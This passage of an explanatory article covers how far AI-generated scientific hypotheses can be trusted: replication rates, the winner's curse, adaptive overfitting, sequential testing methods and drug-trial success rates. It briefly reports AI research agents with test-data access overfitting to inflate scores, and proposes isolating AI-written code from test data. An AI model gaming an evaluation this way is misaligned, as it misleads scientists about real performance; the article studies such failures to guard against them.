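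Another approach is to ask people to guess which results will replicate. SCORE tried structured group discussions and prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcomes. The groups were right 76 per cent of the time and the markets 78 per cent. About half of the papers replicated, so someone who gave the same answer every time would be right about half the time.

If experts who are right 77 per cent of the time make both kinds of mistake equally often, a favourable judgement from them multiplies the odds by a little over three. This helps decide which candidates to test first, but it is much weaker evidence than the laboratory test in the protein example.

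Automated systems built by three teams did worse. One used bots that traded in a prediction market, and none consistently predicted which claims would replicate. Brian Nosek, one of SCORE's leaders, told The New York Times that the software was "picking up some kind of signal" but was far from accurate enough to use alone. SCORE began in 2019, so these results are weak evidence about the much stronger AI models of late 2026.

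### Failed replications can be wrong too

A replication can miss a true effect. The median power of 99.6 per cent applies only if the original study measured the effect correctly. If the true correlation was 0.10, which was the median in the replications, a replication with the median sample of 545 would detect it only about 65 per cent of the time.

The replication may also differ from the original in some way that matters. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that showed participants material about President Obama. A team repeating it today could use material about Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of the original produced the effect, and that may be unknown.

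The protein tests had a similar problem. Twist tested designs against the target protein RBX1 while RBX1 was attached to another protein that covered part of its surface. A design that binds to the covered part could fail this test even if it binds to RBX1 alone, so Shanehsazzadeh gave less weight to failures at Twist.

A successful replication can also be wrong. If the second team copied a faulty measure from the original study, both teams may find the same effect and misinterpret it in the same way.

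These objections are good reasons not to reject a claim after one failed replication, but they don't explain the overall result. Effects were smaller in the replications for 80 per cent of the papers where the researchers could compare effect sizes. Random error alone would make replication effects larger about as often as smaller. Either the original studies exaggerated their effects or the replications systematically weakened them. The tendency to publish mostly positive results is a well-documented reason to expect exaggeration.

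### How often do AI hypotheses hold up?

Tests of AI-generated hypotheses are harder to summarise than tests of proteins, because a success rate depends on the number of failures as well as successes. Ding and colleagues say that systems that check their ideas in a laboratory, such as Robin, have nominated real candidates. To judge how much to trust the next nomination, people also need to know how many nominations failed. Shanehsazzadeh reported the outcome of every design in the Claude experiment, so both numbers are available there.

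AI systems increasingly choose the experiments as well as the hypotheses, and they may choose experiments that would succeed even if the hypothesis were wrong.

In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, Cang (2026) tested this with simulated experiments. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, had to find the equation behind a set of measurements. The true curve declined smoothly except for a narrow peak, which the starting data missed. In each of 12 rounds, a model proposed equations and chose two new points to measure.

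Over 32 trials, Sonnet 5.5 solved seven and GPT-6.1-Sol solved none. The models tended to measure where their leading equations disagreed. These were all smooth curves without a peak, so they disagreed mostly at one end of the range and hardly at all where the actual peak was. GPT-6.1-Sol measured inside the peak region in only one trial, while choosing points at random would have put a measurement there in 82 per cent of trials.

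Most of these experiments had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Away from the peak, the measurements would have been almost the same whether or not the peak existed, so their agreement with a smooth curve was almost no evidence against a peak. A scientist who knew only that the AI's equation had matched dozens of measurements would have been badly misled.

Sonnet 5.5 found the right equation in all ten trials where it measured at three or more places in the peak region. The models could revise their ideas once they had the right data. This was a small artificial problem, and neither model could run code, so the success rates may not carry over to real laboratories. The same mistake could still happen there, and people can guard against it by asking whether a wrong hypothesis could also have passed each experiment.

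### Do human replication rates apply to AI?

SCORE's 49 per cent depends on the share of tested hypotheses that were true, the quality of the tests and which results were published. All of these may differ for AI, so the figure doesn't imply that half of AI findings will also fail.

Some differences favour AI output. A company can publish every protein design it tests, including the failures, which avoids the selective publication that makes published papers look better than they are. Protein binding is also easier to measure than most effects in social science, where the true correlation may be only 0.10.

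Other differences, though, make one successful experiment weaker evidence. AI systems can produce hypotheses with very little effort, so people may test many more unlikely ones, which lowers the share of tested hypotheses that are true. An AI system that runs a hundred analyses and writes up the best one has the same problem as a researcher who does this, on a larger scale.

AI hypotheses also build on human papers. Suppose an AI system proposes a drug target based on two published findings, and the proposal is right only if both findings are. If each finding independently has an even chance of being right, the proposal has at most a one in four chance before it is tested. The cancer biology project is more relevant to hypotheses like this than SCORE, because it repeated the kind of animal and cell experiments that drug researchers rely on.

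## What happens when a test picks the best of many candidates?

Chemists who receive 1,000 AI-designed proteins usually score them all and continue with the one that scored best. That score is probably too high, because the top score out of 1,000 is likely to reflect both a good protein and a lucky measurement. Statisticians call this overestimate the *winner's curse*.

### Why the best score is too high

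*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates the curse with three candidates, each worth exactly zero. The test's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of scores fall between −1 and 1. Each candidate scores zero on average, but the highest of the three scores averages 0.85.

The gap grows with the number of candidates. A single score falls below 3.2 about 99.93 per cent of the time. The chance that 1,000 scores all fall below 3.2 is 0.9993 to the power of 1,000, which is about one half. So if a laboratory tests 1,000 worthless candidates, the best one will score above 3.2 about half the time.

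| Worthless candidates tested | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The curse also affects candidates that have real value. Suppose candidate A scores highest, but candidate B is truly the best. A's score is at least as high as B's score, which on average equals B's true value. B's true value is at least as high as A's. So A's score is, on average, at least as high as A's true value, and higher whenever errors can change which candidate wins.

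The winner's score is less inflated when the candidates really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three candidates whose true values are evenly spaced. If the values are one unit apart, the test picks the best candidate 73 per cent of the time and the winner's score is too high by 0.54 on average (the original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error). If they are three units apart, the test picks the best one 98 per cent of the time and the excess is only 0.07. An AI system that proposes hundreds of slight variations on one design is closer to the case where all the candidates are equal.

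Journals that favour positive results create the same bias in published effects.

### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each score towards the average of all the candidates:

*corrected score = average + (variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)) × (score − average)*

Suppose a laboratory measures the strength of 1,000 alloys. Their true strengths average 500 megapascals with a standard deviation of 10, and the measurement errors also have a standard deviation of 10. The highest measurement will be about 546 megapascals. Because the true strengths and the errors vary equally, on average half of that alloy's lead over the mean comes from measurement error, and its true strength is about 523.

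The laboratory can make this correction without knowing the true strengths. It can measure one alloy several times to estimate the variance of the errors, and subtract that from the variance of all the scores. If the alloys are all equally strong, nothing is left after the subtraction, and the correction moves every score to the average.

The correction can also change which candidate ranks first. Suppose the true values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One candidate scores 3 on a crude test whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, and another scores 2 on a precise test whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Their corrected scores are 0.6 and 1.6, so the second candidate is the better choice.

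Estimating the average and the spread from the candidates themselves is called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Gelman's team published a similar correction a year after Smith and Winkler. Other papers have cited that correction three times in the two decades since.

The method assumes the candidates come from one population. If 999 of the alloys are variations on ordinary steel and one is a completely new material, the average of the steels is a poor guide to the new one.

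### When a few errors are very large

The formula also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, where very large errors almost never happen. Laboratory errors can be much larger than this assumption implies, as when GDF-8 stuck to the sensors in the protein tests.

Suppose a fault in the machine adds 100 megapascals to the reading in 1 per cent of the alloy tests. About ten of the 1,000 alloys get a faulty reading, and the winner is almost certainly one of them. Its reading averages about 622, but its true strength averages only 511. Correcting the reading by halving its distance from the average of all the alloys gives 561, which is still about 50 too high.

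Without the faults, the winner would have had a true strength of about 523. The faults therefore worsen both the choice of alloy and the estimate of its strength. A laboratory that knew about the faults would prefer an alloy that scored 545 to one that scored 622.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows mathematically that demanding higher and higher test scores keeps finding better candidates if the test's errors are independent of true value, large errors are rare enough (as with a bell curve), and there is no upper limit on how good a candidate can be. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it.

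*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the outcome can be much worse if the errors follow a power law, under which huge errors are uncommon but not negligible. Among the highest-scoring candidates, a higher score can then mean a worse candidate. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses one case where the size of the error depends on the candidate's true value, and choosing the highest score drives the true value towards zero.

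Laboratories usually have too few measurements to know how common very large errors are, so the safest response to a score far above the rest is to measure that candidate again.

### How a test set leaks

The discussion so far assumes that the list of candidates was fixed before anyone saw a result. But people often use the results to choose the next candidates, which may then fit chance features of the test. Statisticians call this *adaptive overfitting*.

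Suppose a hospital has 1,000 photographs of skin, half of which show cancer. A developer writes 100 programs that guess at random and scores each one on the photographs. The programs average 50 per cent, and the best gets about 54 per cent.

The developer can get a higher score by using all the results. Some programs scored below 50 per cent, so the developer reverses all their answers. Each of the 100 programs is now right slightly more than half the time, purely by chance. The developer then combines the programs by majority vote, which adds up these small chance advantages, and the vote scores about 60 per cent.

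| Random programs tested | Best single program | Majority vote | Either one on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 99% | 50% |

With *k* candidates and *n* test items, the error in the best score grows roughly in proportion to √(ln *k* ÷ *n*) if the list of candidates is fixed in advance. If people can use earlier results to choose new candidates, the error can grow in proportion to √(*k* ÷ *n*). Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates with the same accuracy therefore takes about twice as many test items for a fixed list, but may take 100 times as many for an adaptive search.

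Few developers would do this on purpose, but they get a similar effect when they repeatedly change a program and keep the changes that raise its score. Each decision carries a little information about the test set into the program. An AI system can repeat this cycle far more often than a person can.

### A test set that people can reuse

One solution is to use each test set only once, but test sets are expensive. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) how people can reuse a test set many times if they learn very little from it each time.

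The Thresholdout method uses two sets of data. Analysts can use the training set freely, but only a program can see the holdout set. When an analyst submits a claim, such as "this model is right 80 per cent of the time", the program compares the model's results on the two sets. If they are close, the analyst learns only that the claim holds up. If they are far apart, the analyst has overfitted and receives the holdout result with random noise added. Adding noise is a technique from differential privacy, which is a way to publish statistics without revealing much about any one person in the data.

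Most honest checks barely use up the holdout, so the number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with its size, but the number of times analysts can overfit grows only with the square of its size. Other researchers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can answer many more questions than the square of the holdout's size if the person asking knows the true distribution and is trying to break the method.

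Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a similar idea on AI research agents. After each model it trained, an agent learned only whether that model beat the best one so far. If the agent can submit 50 models and stops after seven improvements, the improvements can fall in about 14 million different patterns. The final model depends on the test set only through this pattern, so the agent is in effect choosing from a fixed list of 14 million models.

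The error depends on the logarithm of this number, so it grows slowly as the number rises. With 5,000 test items and 95 per cent confidence overall, the first model's score is within 2.4 percentage points of the truth and the seventh improved model's is within 4.7. With 50 items, which is more typical of a laboratory experiment, the margins would be ten times as wide and almost useless.

The agents did at least as well with these one-word answers as with full scores on eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. They also overfitted surprisingly little in normal use. Bertran and colleagues think this is because successful strategies are simple. In their tests, a fresh agent that hadn't seen the test data could largely match the original agent's performance from a description of about 32 tokens, or a couple of dozen words.

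Agents overfitted more when the researchers gave them access to the test data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10 per cent better than on fresh data. Fresh agents couldn't reproduce those gains from short descriptions, so this check caught every overfitted checkpoint, but it also flagged about 9 per cent of the others. The small amount of overfitting in normal use therefore depends partly on the agents' instructions.

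### Searching where the predictor is wrong

Designers often score candidates with a computer model before making any. A program that predicts how well a protein binds can rate millions of sequences in the time a laboratory needs to test a few. The designers then keep the sequences with the highest scores, but some score high because the program overestimates how well they bind.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an example that can be applied to drug doses. Suppose a drug's benefit rises steadily up to 98 per cent of the maximum dose, then drops to zero at the maximum. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line that starts at zero. The line fits well almost everywhere, with a typical error of about 8 per cent of the peak benefit. But it predicts the greatest benefit at the maximum dose, where the real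 benefit is zero.

More data would not help, because the line has the wrong shape. Checking its average accuracy would not help either, because nearly all of its error is in the small range of doses that the search picks.

Protein design has the same problem. The sequences with the best predicted scores are often unlike any that laboratories have measured, so the predictor has little relevant data. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused Oracles for Model-Based Design*, proposed retraining the predictor during the search, giving more weight to measured examples that resemble the current designs. This only works if such examples exist.

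Newer methods try to measure how far people can trust the predictions. *CONFHIT* (Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun, 2026) tests whether a batch of new molecules contains at least one that works. It mixes the batch with molecules that earlier tests found inactive and shuffles them many times. If the real batch has better predictions than nearly all the shuffled ones, the method certifies that it contains a working molecule, then looks for the smallest part of the batch it can still certify. Otherwise, it reports that confidence is too low.

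If the user sets the level at 5 per cent, at most 5 per cent of batches with no working molecule will get a certificate. This is a false positive rate, so the share of certified batches that contain no working molecule may be much higher. Chemists still have to find out which molecule works.

The guarantee requires that a molecule's structure determines its activity in the same way for old and new molecules. It also requires a good estimate of how much more common each kind of molecule is among the new designs than in the old data. That estimate is hardest to make for the most novel designs, which are often the ones people most want to know about.

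*Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) allows for errors in that estimate. Its method gives a range of forecasts for each new design, and the range gets wider as the designs move away from the measured data. The range shows uncertainty that a single number would hide, but if it is very wide, the laboratory learns little except that it needs to run the experiment.

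### Refugees and jobs that did not exist

The most detailed recent dispute about the winner's curse concerns algorithms that recommend where newly arrived refugees should live. Governments and charities make this decision, and an algorithm can use past records to recommend the place where each person is most likely to find work. Studies had estimated that following the recommendations would raise employment by 22 to 75 per cent.

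Nobody could observe how refugees would have done in places where they never lived, so researchers used a model to predict it. In the original 2018 study, they used the same model to recommend places and to estimate the benefit.

Bastani and colleagues simulated a version in which the algorithm could not help. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal score and a score for the place. Because every place took a fixed number of people, swapping refugees changed who found work but not how many were expected to. The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated past refugees, used them to assign 1,000 new ones to 43 places, and repeated this 250 times.

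The method from the 2018 study showed gains of about 60 per cent when the true gain was zero. Two other kinds of model showed smaller false gains.

A common safeguard is to train one model to choose and another, on separate data, to evaluate the choices. This removes errors that come from chance, but not errors that the two models share. For example, if very few people from a certain country have lived in a certain town, both models may make the same wrong guess about people from that country living there.

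The problem is widespread. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024 that used a fitted model to improve decisions and reported the gain. Of these, 53 also used a model to estimate the gain, and 35 used the same model for both. The most common defence was that the model made accurate predictions.

If the original placements were close to random, researchers can use an unbiased alternative. They look only at refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, and give extra weight to those whose placement was unlikely. But few people qualify. With 43 places of equal size, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would.

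Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2018 study, applied this method to the original American data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026). About 34 per cent of the refugees had found work. The original method had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points and the unbiased method predicted 14.2, so the team concluded that the winner's curse had not produced the original result. They suggest that their models tended to predict values close to the average, which has a similar effect to correcting the winner's score.

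But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the unbiased estimate ran from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 28.8. In newer data, the unbiased estimate was 4.3 points, about half of what the model predicted, and the interval again included zero. These results are consistent with either a large benefit or a small one. Bastani and colleagues say their simulation shows only that the usual way of evaluating matching would report a gain whether or not there was one, not that matching fails.

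*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) has since provided better evidence. Swiss officials placed about 2,000 refugee cases between January 2020 and June 2023. A computer randomly gave each case either the algorithm's recommendation or one that imitated the usual procedure, and neither officials nor refugees knew which kind a case had received. Both groups had the same quota for each canton, so the algorithm could not succeed by sending more people to places with more jobs.

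Over the first three years, adults in the usual group worked in 22.3 per cent of months. The algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 4.33. In the final month, the employment rate was 4.6 points higher with the algorithm, less than half of the 11-point gain that the 2018 study had predicted for Switzerland.

The winner's curse does not explain the whole shortfall. The trial had strict nationality quotas that the 2018 estimate ignored, gave the algorithm less information about each person, and started just before the pandemic. Among people who arrived in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points in time worked and the trial found 3.9, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Matching seems to help, but a trial was needed to measure by how much.

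### Testing the winner again

The simplest remedy for the winner's curse is to test the winner again. Errors in the new test did not influence the choice, so they are as likely to make the result too low as too high. This assumes that the new test does not repeat a fault from the first one, and that people choose the candidate before they see the new results. If they test the runner-up whenever the winner does poorly, they are selecting again, and the bias can return.

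Some tests are harder to repeat than others. Measuring a protein a second time takes little effort, but the Swiss researchers had to follow each case for three years.

A laboratory with a fixed budget can make room for the second test by screening fewer candidates. Suppose it can make 1,000 measurements, and the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. If it measures 1,000 candidates once each, the winner's true value will be about 2.3 on average. If it measures 900 candidates once, then measures the best 20 another five times each and picks the highest average, the winner's true value will be about 2.9 on average. The winner's score will still be a little too high on average, because it was the highest of 20. A few more measurements of the winner alone would give an unbiased estimate.

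The split is this favourable only if retesting costs about the same as screening. People running a drug trial usually cannot afford to take 20 candidates forward.

### Limiting false discoveries over time

When an AI system produces hypotheses continuously, there is no single winner to pick. People may want to follow up every hypothesis that passes the test, so they need to limit the share of those that are false. Statisticians call the expected value of that share the *false discovery rate*.

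The usual methods need all the results at once, but an alternative called LORD decides on each hypothesis as it arrives. It uses the *p-value*, the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. LORD starts with a small allowance for error and uses some on each test, so the p-value needed to pass gets lower over time. Each discovery adds to the allowance and raises the threshold again.

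*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) gives an example of this with a target false discovery rate of 5 per cent. The first hypothesis needed a p-value below 0.00027 and passed with 0.00009. The threshold then rose to 0.00247, and the second hypothesis failed with a p-value of 0.048, which would have passed the ordinary 5 per cent standard.

In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 41 per cent of the discoveries were false under the ordinary standard and about 1 per cent were false under LORD. But strict thresholds also miss real effects, particularly after a long run of failures. Laboratories can make up for this with larger experiments, if they can afford them.

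Sargsyan used Lean to prove that LORD controls false discoveries if the p-values are correct, each threshold depends only on earlier results, earlier decisions do not affect later p-values, and the thresholds add up to no more than the error budget. A program can enforce the budget, but a p-value is wrong if an AI system has used the test data to build its model. Sargsyan therefore proposes running AI-written code in an environment that does not contain the test data. This protects private data, but not public datasets that the model can obtain in other ways.

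### Trying to refute one hypothesis many times

People can also run several tests on a single hypothesis. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system of AI agents named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their theories. One agent proposes something that should be measurable if the hypothesis is true. Another runs the experiment or analyses existing data and reports a p-value.

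POPPER turns each p-value into an *e-value*, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. With the setting in the published example, the e-value is 0.5 divided by the square root of the p-value. POPPER multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 20. If there is no real effect, the product also averages at most 1, so it can reach 20 and give a false positive at most 5 per cent of the time. This limit holds even though POPPER decides after each experiment whether to continue.

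In the example, the hypothesis was that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal.

| Round | Test | p-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do the proteins physically interact? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Do the genes' activity levels rise and fall together? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do variants that change ZAP70's activity also change interleukin-2 activity? | No result | – |
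| 4 | Do rare variants of ZAP70 affect related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The final figure implies that the round with no result also halved the product.

Nine experts with doctoral-level training judged hypotheses about as well as POPPER but took ten times as long. POPPER needs more evidence than a single conventional test does. A p-value of 0.05 gives an e-value of only 2.2, so reaching 20 takes four such results in a row.

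The guarantee has three conditions. The system must not choose a test by looking at the data that test will use, and the decision to stop can depend only on results so far. Programmers can enforce both of these fairly well. The third condition, that every effect the agents test for must be absent if the main hypothesis is false, is much harder to ensure. For example, ZAP70 and interleukin-2 could be active in the same tissues because immune cells use both, even if neither regulates the other. The test in round 2 would then find a real correlation and count it as evidence for a false hypothesis. POPPER relies on a language model to screen out irrelevant tests, so the 5 per cent limit depends on that model's judgement.

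The limit also applies to one hypothesis at a time. If people gave POPPER 1,000 false hypotheses, up to 50 could pass on average even if all three conditions held. They would still need a method such as LORD to control false discoveries across the whole set.

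## How many failures get through a chain of tests? The record of drug development

Drug companies test a candidate drug many times, under more and more realistic conditions, before they can sell it. Their trial records cover tens of thousands of attempts, so drug development is one of the best places to see how a long chain of experiments performs. Most drugs that pass the early tests fail a later one.

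### What each stage asks

Chemists first test a new molecule on cells to see whether it reaches its target, then on animals to see whether it helps them and what dose harms them.

Trials in people usually have three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the drug is safe and what dose people can tolerate. Phase 2 tests whether it works against a particular disease. Phase 3 tests whether it works in a larger population and how it compares with the alternatives. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the usual size as 20 to 100 people in Phase 1, up to several hundred in Phase 2 and 300 to 3,000 in Phase 3. After Phase 3, the company applies to the regulator, which reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the drug.

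Because the stages ask different questions, passing one can be weak evidence about the next. A sugar pill would pass Phase 1 easily.

### How many drugs get through

Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, traced the trials of 21,143 compounds between 2000 and 2015. They counted development programmes, meaning one drug for one disease. A programme passed a phase if it moved to the next one, or from Phase 3 to approval. The table gives their results for programmes run by companies.

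| Phase | Programmes with a known result | Moved on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41,040 | about 27,250 | 66.4% |
| 2 | 21,180 | about 10,290 | 48.6% |
| 3 | 7,532 | about 4,440 | 59.0% |

The paper gives the Phase 2 rate as 58.3 per cent, which seems to be a mistake. That is also its rate for infectious diseases alone, and its figures for the nine disease groups combined give 48.6 per cent.

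Multiplying the three shares gives 19.0 per cent, but Wong and colleagues report an overall success rate of 13.8 per cent. The difference comes from programmes that were still running when the data ended. About 6,070 programmes had passed Phase 1 and were still in Phase 2, and about 2,760 more were still in Phase 3. These count as passes in the early rows of the table, but the overall rate leaves them out and divides 4,440 approvals by the 32,210 programmes whose final result was known. A drug can fail in Phase 1 quickly but takes years to reach approval, so leaving out unfinished programmes makes failure look more common. The 19.0 per cent figure assumes that the unfinished programmes will do as well as the finished ones.

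Missing records matter even more. If a drug had a Phase 3 trial but no recorded Phase 2 trial, Wong and colleagues assumed that it had passed Phase 2. The more common method, which counts only recorded steps, gave an overall success rate of only 6.9 per cent on the same data. Wong and colleagues' method may overstate the success rate somewhat, because it can fill in missing passes but not the failures of drugs that left no record in the database.

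A newer estimate, from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, uses records from 2014 to 2023. Of the drugs that entered each phase, 47 per cent passed Phase 1, 28 per cent passed Phase 2 and 55 per cent passed Phase 3. Regulators eventually approved 92 per cent of those that companies submitted. Multiplied together, these rates give the overall success rate of 6.7 per cent.

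| Stage | Pass rate | Drugs left out of 1,000 | Chance that a remaining drug wins approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Phase 1 | – | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| After Phase 1 | 47% | 470 | 14% |
| After Phase 2 | 28% | 132 | 51% |
| After Phase 3 | 55% | 72 | 92% |
| After review | 92% | 67 | – |

The odds rule can turn this into a measure of how informative each pass is. Passing Phase 1 multiplies a drug's odds of approval by about 2.3, passing Phase 2 by 6.2, and passing Phase 3 by 11. Phase 1 is a weak guide to approval because it barely tests whether the drug works.

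Success rates differ widely between diseases. Wong and colleagues found that 3.4 per cent of cancer programmes succeeded, compared with 33.4 per cent of vaccines for infectious diseases. In Citeline's newer *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, the rates range from 4.5 per cent for respiratory drugs to 19.1 per cent for blood diseases.

All these figures start with the first trial in people, but many candidates drop out before that. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* cites an industry survey that starts earlier, with the first safety dose in animals. About 66 per cent of candidates went on to a first human dose and 4.9 per cent of all candidates reached the market, so about 7.5 per cent of those tested in people succeeded.

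An entirely new idea is probably less likely to succeed than these averages suggest. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* estimates that about 4 in 100 programmes that enter animal and laboratory testing produce a licensed drug. But companies copy approaches that work, so a successful target typically has two or more drugs, and the success rate for targets could therefore be about 2 in 100. At that rate, if the attempts were independent, a company would need to pursue 114 targets to have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

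### Are the early tests bad, or are the late tests good?

If most drugs fail in Phase 2, the earlier tests may be poor at keeping out bad drugs, or Phase 2 may be good at catching them. Both seem to be true in drug development.

There is plenty of evidence that early tests are poor. A 2026 review of treatments for sudden injuries, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, followed 83 drug therapies that went from tests in rodents to tests in people. Regulators approved three (3.6 per cent) as new drugs for the condition studied. Another four were qualified successes, and five won approval only in certain regions. Regulators had approved 29 for a different condition, but these included established drugs such as statins, so they are not evidence that the rodent tests worked.

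The later tests look much better, and arithmetic shows why weak early tests still help them. In Norstella's figures, 132 drugs reach Phase 3 and 72 pass. Suppose a drug with no effect has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing by luck (the usual 5 per cent standard, halved because half of all lucky results would make the drug look harmful). At most three or four of the 132 would then pass by luck, or about 5 per cent of the 72.

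If companies instead put all 1,000 drugs straight into Phase 3 trials, and 67 of them were good, about 23 of the other 933 would pass by luck. Roughly a quarter of the drugs that passed would then be ineffective, even though the trials were just as strict. The early tests raise the share of good drugs that reach Phase 3, which makes a pass there more trustworthy.

A bad drug can pass by luck, but it can also pass because the trial measures the wrong outcome, enrols unusual patients, or ends before a rare harm shows up.

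A falling pass rate can be a sign of improvement. More than 75 per cent of drugs passed Phase 1 in 2006–08, and fewer than 40 per cent do now. Norstella attributes part of the fall to biomarkers, measurements such as the level of a substance in the blood that show whether a drug is having its intended effect. Companies can use them to drop an ineffective drug before paying for a larger trial. The Phase 3 pass rate has also fallen recently, but that has no such favourable explanation, because a drug that fails in Phase 3 has passed every earlier test and fails only in a very large trial.

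Some drugs drop out for reasons unrelated to whether they work. Under Wong and colleagues' definition, a drug whose trial met all its goals still counts as a failure if the company then stops developing it. Companies often do this when rivals already have similar drugs. For example, DSP-1181, a drug that AI helped to design, had a good safety record in Phase 1, but its developers dropped it. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that such decisions often involve competition and business strategy as well as the trial results.

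A drug that works can also fail a trial. MedCity News (2023) reported that an AI-discovered schizophrenia drug from the Japanese company Sumitomo had failed in Phase 3. Sumitomo blamed a high placebo response. Patients who took dummy pills also improved a lot, which leaves little room for a drug to do better. The company had an interest in blaming the trial rather than the drug, and only another trial could settle whether the drug works.

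Nobody can count the good drugs lost in the chain of tests, because companies rarely go back to a drug they have dropped. Treating every failed drug as a bad one therefore overstates the number of bad candidates by an unknown amount.

### Why a better test can beat a bigger search

Drug researchers can make and test far more molecules than they could in 1950, yet for decades they got fewer drugs for their money. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) offer an explanation that applies to any search for rare successes.

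*Predictive validity* is the correlation between a test's score and the outcome that matters in use. For an arthritis drug, the score might be the fall in inflammation in a mouse, and the outcome might be the benefit to patients. Predictive validity differs from reliability, which is how closely repeated tests agree. Using more mice can make a test more reliable, but it doesn't make the mice's responses any more like those of patients.

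In their model, every candidate has a score on each test and a true outcome, all of which follow bell curves. A candidate passes a test if its score is high enough, and it is good if its true outcome is high enough. As the correlation between a test's scores and the true outcomes falls, the test passes more bad candidates and rejects more good ones.

One of their examples compares a single good test with a series of weaker ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are good, and each test passes only those that score in the top tenth. With a correlation of 0.9, a single test finds about 71 of the good candidates and wrongly rejects the other 29, so the laboratory screens about 14 candidates for every good one it finds.

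| Correlation with the outcome | Tests in a row | Candidates screened per good one found | Good ones found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 14 | 71 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 70 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 22 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 739 | 1 |

The tests in each series are also correlated with one another to the same degree. One test with a correlation of 0.9 finds more than twice as many good candidates as two tests with correlations of 0.7, and a larger share of the candidates it passes are good.

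Adding tests cuts the share of bad candidates among those that pass. With a correlation of 0.9, that share falls from about 29 per cent after one test to 9 per cent after four, although the laboratory also rejects more of the good ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 52 per cent of the candidates that pass are still bad after four tests, and the laboratory has rejected nearly every good one.

An additional test can even make matters worse if it closely agrees with the first test but has little to do with the outcome. For example, if two tests use the same unusual type of cell, requiring a high score on both favours molecules that suit that cell, whether or not they help patients. Scannell and Bosley therefore warn against calling a test valid just because it agrees with other tests. They recommend adding tests that have a plausible link to the outcome and little correlation with the tests already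 in use.

Their main finding was that, over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the share of good picks more than screening ten times as many candidates did.

The winner's curse helps to explain this. If a laboratory scores 1,000 candidates, the highest score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between score and true value is 0.4, that candidate's true value will on average be only 0.4 × 3.2, or about 1.3, standard deviations above average. Scoring 10,000 candidates raises the highest score to about 3.9 and the top candidate's average true value to 1.5. Scoring 1,000 candidates with a better test, whose correlation is 0.5, gives an average true value of 1.6.

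When the test is already very good, though, testing more candidates helps more than improving the test. With a correlation of 0.9, going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates raises the winner's true value from 2.9 to 3.5, which is higher than even a perfect test on 1,000 candidates would reach. So a large search is worthwhile once a test predicts the outcome well.

Scannell and Bosley use the model to explain a long decline in the productivity of drug research. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. Meanwhile, DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year grew perhaps 800-fold. They suggest that the best laboratory models of disease led to good treatments, which gave companies less reason to keep working on those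 diseases and left researchers with the ones that had no good test.

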